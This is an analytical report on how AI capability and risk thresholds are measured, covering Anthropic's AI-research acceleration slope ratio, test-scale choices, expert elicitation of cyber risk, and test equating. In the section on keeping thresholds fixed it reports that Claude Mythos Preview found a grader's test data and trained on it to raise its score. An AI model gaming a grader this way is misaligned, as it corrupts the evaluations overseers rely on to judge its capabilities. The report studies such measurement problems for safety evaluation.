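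A doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if automation helped cause it, so the company uses the trend to rule out acceleration by AI. It reasons that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. But AI could be accelerating research while something else, such as slower growth in computing power, holds overall progress back. The index could also hide an acceleration if it compresses the differences between the strongest models' scores.

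Because the trend had bent upwards, Anthropic had to make a case for what caused the change. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and concluded that the gains came from human research without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the research is sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

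Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and nobody had yet seen what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. That is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but it offers little reassurance about the next model, because Mythos Preview is more capable than earlier models and may help more than they did.

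Another of Anthropic's reasons was that productivity differs from progress. Staff who were surveyed estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made people about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take an uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold, partly because testing promising ideas also takes computing power. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, 40^k = 2 gives k = 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or 1.3. If k were 0.5, the same uplift would double progress. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on k, which is hard to estimate.

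Staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks of use. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

None of these four reasons is an objection to the size of the slope ratio. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave most weight to its daily experience of using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones.

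Later cards show no second bend in the trend. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend line. In July 2026 Opus 5 scored 162.1, nominally Anthropic's highest result, ahead of Mythos 5 at 161.3. Their 95% ranges, 158.0 to 167.3 and 157.3 to 165.4, overlap almost entirely, so Anthropic did not count Opus 5 as a frontier model and left the slope ratios unchanged. Counting it would probably have lowered the later slope, because it scored less than a point above Mythos 5. According to Zinner, Anthropic nevertheless disclosed in November that it had met the acceleration threshold, partly because of its expectations for future models.

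Chance can also make progress appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but when there was no acceleration it still reported one 38% of the time on average. This false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the amount of noise and the period observed. They recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation. Epoch AI adds that real accelerations may be gradual, whereas the method assumes a single break in the trend.

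In real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress on the capability index sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95 times the earlier rate. They link the faster progress to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared later that year. If they are right, a new technique can nearly double the measured rate without any automation of research.

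### Two gains of 16 points

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that all the leading developers could share, which is met when AI makes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. The fivefold figure comes from OpenAI's framework, which describes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. They argue that this can match Anthropic's doubling. A year at double speed produces one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months of progress, which is also a year more than normal.

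They applied this threshold to Mythos Preview using scores read from Anthropic's chart. For the baseline, they used the rise from 122 for Claude 3 Opus to 138 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. For the recent rate, they used the rise from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview over 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.29, but that model came out 61 days before Mythos Preview, less than the required three months.

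Both gains are 16 points, so the ratio of 2.66 comes entirely from the difference in elapsed time (357/134). It correctly compares rates of progress in capability only if the two gains represent equal increases in capability. The table shows the ratio recalculated on the stretched scale from earlier and on one that compresses high scores.

| Scale | First gain | Second gain | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
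| x (the index) | 16 | 16 | 2.66 |
| e^(x/20) | 546 | 1,726 | 8.4 |
| ln(x − 100) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.5 |

All three scales rank the four models in the same order. On the index, the rate of progress is more than twice the baseline but well below five times it. On the exponential scale, the rate is more than five times the baseline, and on the logarithmic scale it is less than twice the baseline.

An evaluator can use such a threshold without knowing the correct scale exactly. The ratio reaches 5 only if the second gain represents at least 1.9 times as much progress as the first, and it falls below 2 only if the second gain represents less than three-quarters as much. People could reasonably disagree about whether the second condition holds, but they would need a stronger argument to claim that the first does. The finding that Mythos Preview did not reach a ratio of 5 is therefore more secure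 than the finding that it exceeded 2.

The ratio also depends on measurement error and the choice of dates. If Mythos Preview's true score were four points lower or higher, about the width of the error range that Anthropic gave for Mythos 5, the ratio would be 2.0 or 3.3. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from when a model became available inside the company, partly because a developer could delay a release to stay below the threshold. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that day, but still using the public release date for Opus 4.5, would shorten the interval to 92 days and raise the ratio to 3.9.

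Anterola and colleagues use a formula that assumes scores rise in a straight line over time, and they recommend taking logarithms if the scores grow exponentially instead. In effect, they choose the scale on which past progress was steady. This convention is workable, and it defines "acceleration" as a departure from the historical pattern. But any rising trend looks straight on some scale, so the straightness is not evidence that capability grew at a constant rate. The convention also gives no direct guidance for scores above those in the baseline period, where a new frontier model will score.

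### Test-score gaps and teacher ratings

Education researchers have had the same argument about children's progress. Suppose typical pupils in two groups score 20 and 30 when they start school and 60 and 75 a few years later. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, but on a natural logarithmic scale it has shrunk from 0.41 to 0.22.

In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang studied two large American surveys in which the reading gap between Black and white children appeared to widen in the first years of school. They rescaled the scores in ways that kept the children in the same order. Plausible rescalings made the gap shrink in one survey and greatly reduced its growth in the other. Bond and Lang concluded that the choice of test scale probably explained all of the growth up to first grade and some of the growth between first and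 third grade.

Value-added ratings, which judge teachers and schools by how much their pupils' scores rise, also depend on the size of gains. A teacher whose pupils start with low scores may look better or worse depending on how large the scale makes gains at the bottom compared with gains at the top. Dale Ballou argued in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (2009) that it is hard to confirm that a test meets the conditions under which item response theory produces an interval scale. Even a test that meets them may space levels of achievement in a way that educators find implausible. He proposed methods that use only the order of pupils' scores and showed that switching to them changed teachers' ratings.

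In *The Gains From Vertical Scaling* (2013), Derek Briggs and Ben Domingue compared ratings of schools on several versions of a scale that covered many grades. They found that comparisons between schools depended on the scale mainly when it made the spread of scores shrink considerably from grade to grade. But the scale mattered most for questions about how much pupils had grown, and a slope ratio is used to answer that kind of question about AI models.

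Methods based on order are also harder to apply to AI progress. Andrew Ho, who showed how proficiency cutoffs distort trends, has proposed measuring a gap by the chance that a random pupil in one group outscores a random pupil in the other. This number is the same on every scale that preserves the order. But when a single new model scores higher than all earlier ones, the order shows only that it is the best, not how much better it is. Researchers can measure a time lag without an interval scale, for instance when one company matches another's model eight months later. They cannot do this for a frontier model, because no earlier model has reached its level.

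In a 2018 paper, Bond and Lang instead replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large but roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. The units on this scale have a clear meaning, but someone who cared about earnings instead of education might need different spacing between scores.

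### Computing power and working time as units

Anthropic's policy explains "double" in terms of effective compute, a unit outside the capability index that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. A new model's effective compute can be defined as the computing power that an older training method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. To find it, an evaluator only has to judge when two models are equally capable, which an ordinal scale allows, so stretching the capability index would not change the result. Because computing power has a true zero, it is also meaningful to say that one model has double the effective compute of another.

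Nobody trains models with outdated methods at enormous cost just to see when they match newer ones, so researchers have to extrapolate. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, but their results ranged from almost no reduction to a factor of 50. Two models that match on one set of benchmarks may also differ on another.

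Anthropic calculates its slope ratio from index points, not effective compute. A ratio of 2 corresponds to the policy's "double" only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Ho and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between capability and the logarithm of training compute. But they also found that a tenfold increase in training compute raised capability by different amounts in three families of Llama models: 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 units. They were suspicious of the lowest figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

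If the relationship between effective compute and the index is the same across the whole scale, its steepness cancels out of the slope ratio. If it weakens as models improve, each index point represents more effective compute at the top of the scale than at the bottom. For example, if a tenfold increase in effective compute added 0.46 points during the baseline period and 0.28 points recently, the ratio of 2.66 on the index would become 4.4 in effective compute, which is still below 5, but not by much.

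Human working time is another possible unit. METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. Their method uses an item response model too, but with the logarithm of the human time in place of an estimated difficulty.

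The index and the time horizon are closely related. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon explained 85% of the variation. On that line, if capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

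Comparing rates of progress still requires choosing whether to measure gains in hours or in doublings of the time horizon. If every 5 points double the time horizon, the two 16-point gains are 3.2 doublings each, and the second rate is still 2.66 times the first. Measured in hours, the second gain is about 24 times as large as the first, and progress is about 65 times as fast. METR estimates that the horizon was about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That increase is about 1.3 doublings, but in hours it exceeds all earlier progress in AI combined.

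Measuring the time horizon in hours may be better for estimating how much paid work a model could take over. Doublings are more natural for comparing rates of progress, and they match how Anthropic's policy treats effective compute. A threshold should therefore specify "doublings of the time horizon per year" rather than just "progress".

The human times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. Using contractors' times would leave rates of progress unchanged if contractors always took ten times as long, because every horizon would move by the same number of doublings. But if their disadvantage grows with the length of the task, using their times would change the spacing of the scale and therefore the measured acceleration. Long tasks are also scarce. By May 2026,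 Anterola and colleagues considered the measure close to saturation because the best models failed only a few of its tasks, and they chose the Epoch index for their threshold instead.

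## Tying scores to a probability of harm

Even a perfect measure of how fast models improve would not show how likely they are to cause harm. A threshold such as "probability of harm below p" needs a calibrated score. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 attempted attacks a 10% chance of success, about 10 should succeed, although luck could easily produce anything from 4 to 16.

A score has to separate dangerous cases from the others, as well as give calibrated probabilities. Suppose half of all attackers use a capable model and succeed 18% of the time, while the other half use a weak one and succeed 2% of the time. A forecaster who gives every attempt a 10% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help a developer decide which model needs safeguards.

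### The cutoff that a probability would allow

Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause a loss L with probability p. Safeguards cost C and prevent a share r of the expected loss. Without them, the expected loss is pL. With them, the total expected cost is C + (1 − r)pL. Safeguards are therefore worthwhile if

C + (1 − r)pL < pL, or p > C/(rL).

If safeguards cost $20 million and prevent 80% of a $10 billion loss (L), the cutoff probability is 20 million/(0.8 × 10 billion), or 0.25%. L has to include harm to outsiders, because a company that counted only its own losses would use a smaller L and tolerate a higher probability of disaster.

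The loss from a disaster that has never happened is hard to estimate, and any error in the estimate shifts the cutoff proportionally. The table uses a hypothetical calibrated test on which scores of 40, 60 and 80 correspond to a 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% chance of the loss.

| Loss, L | Cutoff for p | Scores that call for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.5% | None |
| $10 billion | 0.25% | 60 and 80 |
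| $100 billion | 0.025% | 40, 60 and 80 |

A tenfold error in L in either direction is enough to change the policy from safeguards for no model to safeguards for all three. A developer that is unsure of L should use its average. If the three losses in the table are equally likely, the average is $37 billion and the cutoff is about 0.07%. This is well below the 0.25% for the middle estimate because the largest loss accounts for most of the average.

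### Five experts and five hacking challenges

Nobody has a long record of test scores and the disasters that followed, so researchers ask experts to estimate the probability of harm. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, piloted this approach with Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 later solved almost all of them. Cybench lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each challenge, which roughly ranks the challenges by difficulty.

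The experts considered a criminal group that breaks into a large company's network through targeted phishing emails. They estimated the chance that the group would then create and deploy malware, which is only one step of the attack. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. For each of five challenges, taken in order of difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest challenge its AI model could solve.

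The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them for misinterpreting what was asked. With the models available at the time, the estimated chance of success rose from 25% to between 30% and 35%. With a model that could solve all of Cybench, it rose to between 40% and 65%.

The experts discussed the challenges in two separate groups, and their final estimates differed sharply. The table shows averages for the five experts who gave a final estimate for every challenge.

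| Fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model able to solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems. On the hardest challenge, the five estimates averaged 58%, but none was between 38% and 70%.

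These five opinions are also not fully independent, because the members of each group heard one another's arguments before giving their final answers. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard the challenge was to whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the challenges kept getting harder.

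Murray and colleagues concluded that building more challenges of this kind would not settle the disagreement. The experts knew exactly what the model could do on the test but disagreed about what that meant for a real attack. Tests that resemble the attack more closely, such as uplift trials, would leave less room for disagreement.

### From one step to a year's damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended this approach to whole attacks. Their method has six steps:

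1. Choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using incident records and case studies.
4. Choose tests that are relevant to each quantity.
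5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could do the test's tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

In an invented example, 100 groups of attackers each make 20 attempts a year, and an attack has three stages with success rates of 50%, 25% and 40%. The chance of completing all three is 5%, so 100 of the 2,000 attempts succeed. At $1 million each, they cause $100 million of damage a year. If AI raises the success rate of the middle stage to 38%, as Group B thought the strongest model would, the damage rises to $152 million. With Group A's estimate of 72%, it rises to $288 million. The experts disagree about only one stage, but the added damage is $52 million using Group B's estimate and $188 million using Group A's.

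For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a range of possible results.

In a small check of the method, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false figures. This suggests that a specialist can spot badly wrong baseline figures, but the check did not cover small errors or guesses about what future AI will change.

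The method probably underestimates total harm when a few enormous events cause most of it, because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of outcomes. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extreme risks separately. They also leave out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. If AI doubled the success rate and the better odds attracted twice as many attackers, the damage would quadruple.

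### How far the cyber estimates spread

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability takes about 50 estimates per expert in each round, so the researchers also used five "simulated experts", which were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of cybersecurity specialist.

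The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement on both also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their other estimates were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human and simulated figures for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

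The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the group average might be expected to give wider ranges. The correlation between this distance and the width of the ranges was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another. These correlations don't show who was right, but they are a reason not to assume that the width of a combined range measures uncertainty accurately.

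With the best AI models of October 2025, the estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage by the most capable state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder these attackers, but part of the fall occurred because they often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $20 million, an average of $2.9 million. A simulated expert who expects AI to raise the typical damage to $1.5 million, but gives a narrow range around that figure, cuts the average by almost half.

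Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Rough estimates could still be enough for some decisions. With a cutoff of 0.25%, an estimate of 5% calls for safeguards even if it is ten times too high. An estimate of 0.1% that could be ten times too low is inconclusive, because the true probability could be on either side of the cutoff.

### Updating a probability as evidence arrives

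In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues criticise thresholds that treat a model as risky above a line and safe below it. They propose using Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use to combine their estimates. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. When new evidence changes the probability of one quantity, a computer updates the rest.

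For example, suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can write expert-level malware. If it can, 30% of attacks that use the model will succeed; if it can't, 10% will. The overall chance that an attack succeeds is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 14%. The developer then runs a test that 90% of models with the ability pass, along with 30% of those without it. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to 43%, and the chance that an attack succeeds rises to 18.6%. If the model fails, these chances fall to 3% and 10.7%.

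The test result shifts the estimated probability of harm but is not decisive on its own, and a later incident report could shift the estimate again. The developer still has to decide whether to add safeguards, so it needs a cutoff for the final probability, which Jackson and colleagues do not propose. Their network would move the threshold from the test score to the estimated risk, which at least takes all the evidence into account.

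The result also depends on how much weight the experts get. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as equivalent to a set number of observed cases. Suppose an expert estimates that 10% of attacks succeed, and investigators then observe 9 successes in 30 attacks. If the opinion counts as 20 cases with 2 successes, the updated estimate is 11/50, or 22%. If it counts as 200 cases with 20 successes, the estimate is 29/230, or 13%. With enough real cases the weight stops mattering, but with none the estimate is still the expert's original 10%.

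### An extra $67.9 billion a year

Anterola and colleagues applied their formula, attempts times success probability times harm, to an actual model. They calculated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to cyberattack damage.

They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this total among ten types of attack and estimated how much AI would increase the number of attempts and, for some types, the success rate. Part of their evidence came from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Earlier models had never completed it.

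The researchers used their judgment to divide the damage among attack types and to set the assumed increases, and they describe both as illustrative. About 73% of the added damage comes from phishing and other attacks that need little skill, but this share follows from how they divided the total. They also assume that AI does not help defenders. The total added damage would fall to $43.1 billion if better defences cancelled half of the increase in low-skill attacks, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it.

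Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion damage limit in the Californian and New York laws. Every figure scales with the $500 billion baseline, so the baseline's range alone would put the added damage between about $14 billion and $136 billion, well over the limit even at the low end. But the laws refer to damage from a single incident, and most of the estimated total comes from a very large number of small attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model would cause the kind of catastrophe the laws describe.

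They do not use the dollar figure as a threshold. Their lowest proposed threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on the simulated network is distinguishable from zero. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower end of the rate's error range to be above zero. But with the method they chose, even one success puts the lower end above zero (at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts). One success is therefore enough to meet the threshold, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of meeting it in ten attempts.

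### Checking the estimates against events

Real incidents provide a partial check on cyber estimates. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistently collected figures show no rise, something in the model is wrong. A prediction of only a "significant" increase is much harder to disprove.

Smaller predictions are harder to check too. An extra $67.9 billion would raise the $500 billion total by about 14%, which could easily go unnoticed when the total might be anything from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but victims report only a fraction of cybercrime, and that fraction can change. If losses rose, investigators would still have to find out how much of the increase was due to AI.

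Researchers have a better chance of checking predictions about individual stages of an attack. Attackers send phishing emails in huge numbers, so a security company could compare the predicted success rate with the actual rate in thousands of cases. This would show which experts tend to overestimate or underestimate, but it would not confirm the predictions for rare attacks on power grids.

For biological weapons, there is almost nothing to compare the estimates with. Anterola and colleagues observe that sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the full chain succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. The absence of attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the annual chance were constant, 50 years without an attack would show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 6%. Showing that it was below 0.25%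 would take about 1,200 years without an attack. The attack-free years so far also came mostly before the AI models whose effect is in question.

Experiments can provide a few of the numbers needed to estimate the probability of harm. Trials such as the study of novices in a laboratory measure how often people succeed at harmless versions of some stages of an attack, but they can't show how many people would attempt one or how many would die.

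The experts also have to agree on how the stages fit together. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If the attacker must complete every stage and has a 0.1% chance of completing all the stages after planning, then raising the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100% raises the overall chance of success only from 0.05% to 0.1%. But there may be several ways to complete a stage. If an attacker can obtain materials in two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Experts disagree about how many real alternatives exist, and records of past attacks cannot resolve the disagreement.

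Anterola and colleagues therefore describe a threshold that developers could apply once experts have estimated AI's effect on the hardest stages, but they do not quantify biological risk themselves, and nobody has yet published suitable estimates. Such estimates will remain structured opinion until there are outcomes to test them against. They can expose a disagreement that a phrase like "significantly help" would hide, but a panel's agreement on a probability of 0.2% is not evidence that its estimates are well calibrated.

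### When attackers, defences or access change

A well-calibrated score can become inaccurate even if the model and the test stay the same. A hospital that knows the death rate for each grade of patient has to recalculate those rates when a better treatment arrives. Similarly, the risk from an AI model depends on who uses it and what defenses they face. Suppose that in one year, attackers make 1,000 attempts with models that score 70 on some test, and 3% succeed. The table shows how later changes could affect that result.

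| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original year | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Defenders fix more flaws | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Skilled groups start using the models | 1,000 | 8% | 80 |
| Restricted models become public | 20,000 | 3% | 600 |

In the last row, the score is still calibrated for a single attempt, but the number of successful attacks has risen twentyfold. Anterola and colleagues account for access by multiplying the harm under public access by a factor for each kind of release. The factor is below 1 when a company restricts access, and can be above 1 when it publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections. To bring the added damage from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements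 showing that any existing restrictions achieve this.

Acting on a score also distorts the incident data used to recalibrate it. If developers add strong safeguards to every model that scores above 60, and the safeguards work, high-scoring models may cause fewer incidents than low-scoring ones. Someone who looked only at the incidents might conclude that high scores were safe and remove the safeguards. A fair comparison would require estimating how many incidents the high-scoring models would have caused without the safeguards.

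### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what developers should do while risk estimates are this unreliable. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most one failure per billion flight hours of the kind that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

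Some industries use two limits. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An upper limit is useful because the cutoff formula compares only costs and benefits, so it can permit a high risk when safeguards are expensive. If safeguards against a $10 billion loss cost $800 million instead of $20 million, the formula would permit a 10% chance of that loss.

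Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they refer directly to harm to society, so they can help keep companies to risks that society would accept. Risk thresholds also let developers compare very different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and setting the limit in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. But a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and risk estimates are so uncertain that it could easily do so. Developers know most about their models, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers, so neither has all the information needed to estimate the risk.

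They therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk estimates should inform the capability thresholds without determining them.

The Cybench pilot gives an idea of how much uncertainty this would leave. Suppose a developer decides that a criminal group's chance of deploying malware must not exceed 35%. A model would cross that limit once it could solve the challenge that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, according to Group A's estimates, or the one that took five and a half hours, according to Group B's.

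Gekker and colleagues, who want thresholds that are easy to resolve, cite this proposal and also prefer to rely on capability thresholds. Members of both groups could agree that a model had solved the 42-minute challenge, even if they disagreed about whether that was dangerous. With a risk threshold, they would have to repeat that argument for every new model.

This is a good reason to base release decisions on capability thresholds, but it doesn't remove the need for risk estimates. Setting a threshold requires assumptions about attackers and defences, and those can go out of date even if nobody disputes the test results. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing its assumptions along with the threshold. For example, it might assume five serious attempts a year and set the threshold at the level of ability that gives each a 0.05% chance of success, which keeps the yearly risk at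 about 0.25%. If attempts later doubled, the acceptable chance of success per attempt would fall to 0.025%, and the developer would need to lower the threshold even if no model had improved.

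## Keeping a threshold fixed when tests and models change

A developer can keep the same cut score for years while the ability a model needs to reach it changes. Developers add safeguards because of what a model can do, so they should normally keep the capability level fixed and adjust the cut score to match.

Suppose a test has a cut score of 60%, and a fifth of its questions end up in a new model's training data with their answers. If the model gets all of those right and half of the rest, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. It reaches the cut score but would get only half of a fresh set of questions right. A model can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model found the grader's test data in a forecasting task and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores.

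Better tools raise scores too. An experimental scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's result on the code-speeding test from a 190-fold speedup to 427-fold. This took the model from just below Anthropic's mark for 8 hours of human work (200-fold) to well above its mark for 40 hours (300-fold).

Extra computing also raises scores. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model scored 65 on the testing firm's index, where the median for comparable models is 40, but generated 275 million tokens, 3.8 times the median. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview's results on cyberattack tests were still improving when it reached their token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced higher scores.

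Sometimes a score combines the results of more than one model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5 in which safety filters refused some prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If a filter diverts 10% of the questions to a model that gets 60% of them right, and the stronger model gets 90% of the rest right, the combined score is 87%. Adjusting the filter would change this score even if the stronger model stayed the same.

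These changes call for different responses.

| Change | Score | What users can do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers leak into training data | Rises | No change | Replace the leaked questions |
| Tools improve | Rises | More, if they can get the tools | Keep the cut and retest older models |
| Models use more computing per answer | Rises | More, if they can pay for it | Keep the cut and report the computing used |
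| A harder test replaces the old one | Falls | No change | Lower the cut to match |

Retesting older models is easy to neglect, but a model that a developer has cleared can cross a threshold months after release if somebody builds a better scaffold for it.

Developers can also change the capability a threshold describes while keeping the threshold's name, as Anthropic did when it redefined its novel-weapons threshold in terms of replacing scarce expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this was one of two thresholds Anthropic reworded between its February and August 2026 Risk Reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considered replacing scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried that the new wording left out other routes to a weapon. Adjusting scores cannot make results under the old and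 new wordings comparable, because the wordings describe different abilities.

### Equating two versions of a test

Testing organisations regularly replace their exams and use equating to make scores from the old and new versions interchangeable. In a common design, both versions share a set of questions called an anchor.

Suppose the old test has 100 questions and a cut score of 60. The new test also has 100 questions, 20 of which come from the old one. Last year's models took the old test, and this year's took the new one.

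| | Average on the whole test | Average on the 20 anchor questions |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's models, old test | 55 | 11 |
| This year's models, new test | 57 | 13 |

If the anchor is representative of the old test, the new test is about 8 points harder, even though the average score rose from 55 to 57. This year's models answered two more of the 20 anchor questions correctly than the earlier models did, a gain of 10 percentage points, so they would have averaged about 65 on the old test. The equivalent cut score on the new test is therefore 60 − 8 = 52. If the developer kept the cut at 60, a model that would have scored 65 on the old test would score about 57 and would not trigger the safeguards.

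This calculation assumes that the new test is 8 points harder for strong and weak models alike. Linear equating also allows for a difference in spread. If this year's models would have had a standard deviation of 20 points on the old test but have one of 16 on the new test, the cut becomes

57 + (16/20) × (60 − 65) = 53.

Small errors in the anchor can move the cut a lot. If this year's models had led by one anchor question instead of two, the cut would be 57, and if they had led by three, it would be 47. Leaked anchor questions are especially damaging. Suppose this year's models had memorised four of the anchor questions and still got 65% of the other 16 right. They would average 14.4 on the anchor, and the evaluator would estimate their score on the old test at 72. The new test would then seem 15 points harder, and the cut would fall to 45. Test-makers therefore check each anchor question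 and drop any that have become much easier than the rest.

Errors also build up when a developer replaces a test repeatedly. If linking each new test to the previous one adds an independent standard error of 2 points, the threshold has a standard error of 4 points after four replacements.

The anchor questions must also appear under the same conditions in both versions. In 1986, reading scores on NAEP, the American assessment of pupils, fell implausibly far at ages 9 and 17. Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but their order, timing and surrounding questions had changed. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick analysed a later experiment that randomly assigned pupils the old or new arrangement, and attributed much of the fall to the changes. AI evaluators can make a similar mistake through their software. Anthropic found a bug that limited models with a million-token context window to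 200,000 tokens, and had to rerun its research tests on Opus 4.6.

### When scores cannot be equated

In 2000, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out the usual requirements for equating two tests. Both tests must measure the same ability and be equally reliable, meaning that their scores are equally consistent over repetitions. The conversion between their scores must work in both directions and be the same whichever group of test-takers the evaluators base it on. Nobody should have a reason to prefer one test to the other.

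When two tests differ in reliability, weak candidates have a reason to prefer the less reliable one. If the threshold is 50%, a model with a true score of 45% has an 18% chance of reaching it on a test with 100 independent questions, and about a 31% chance on a test with 25 equally hard questions. No conversion of scores can make these two tests interchangeable for that model.

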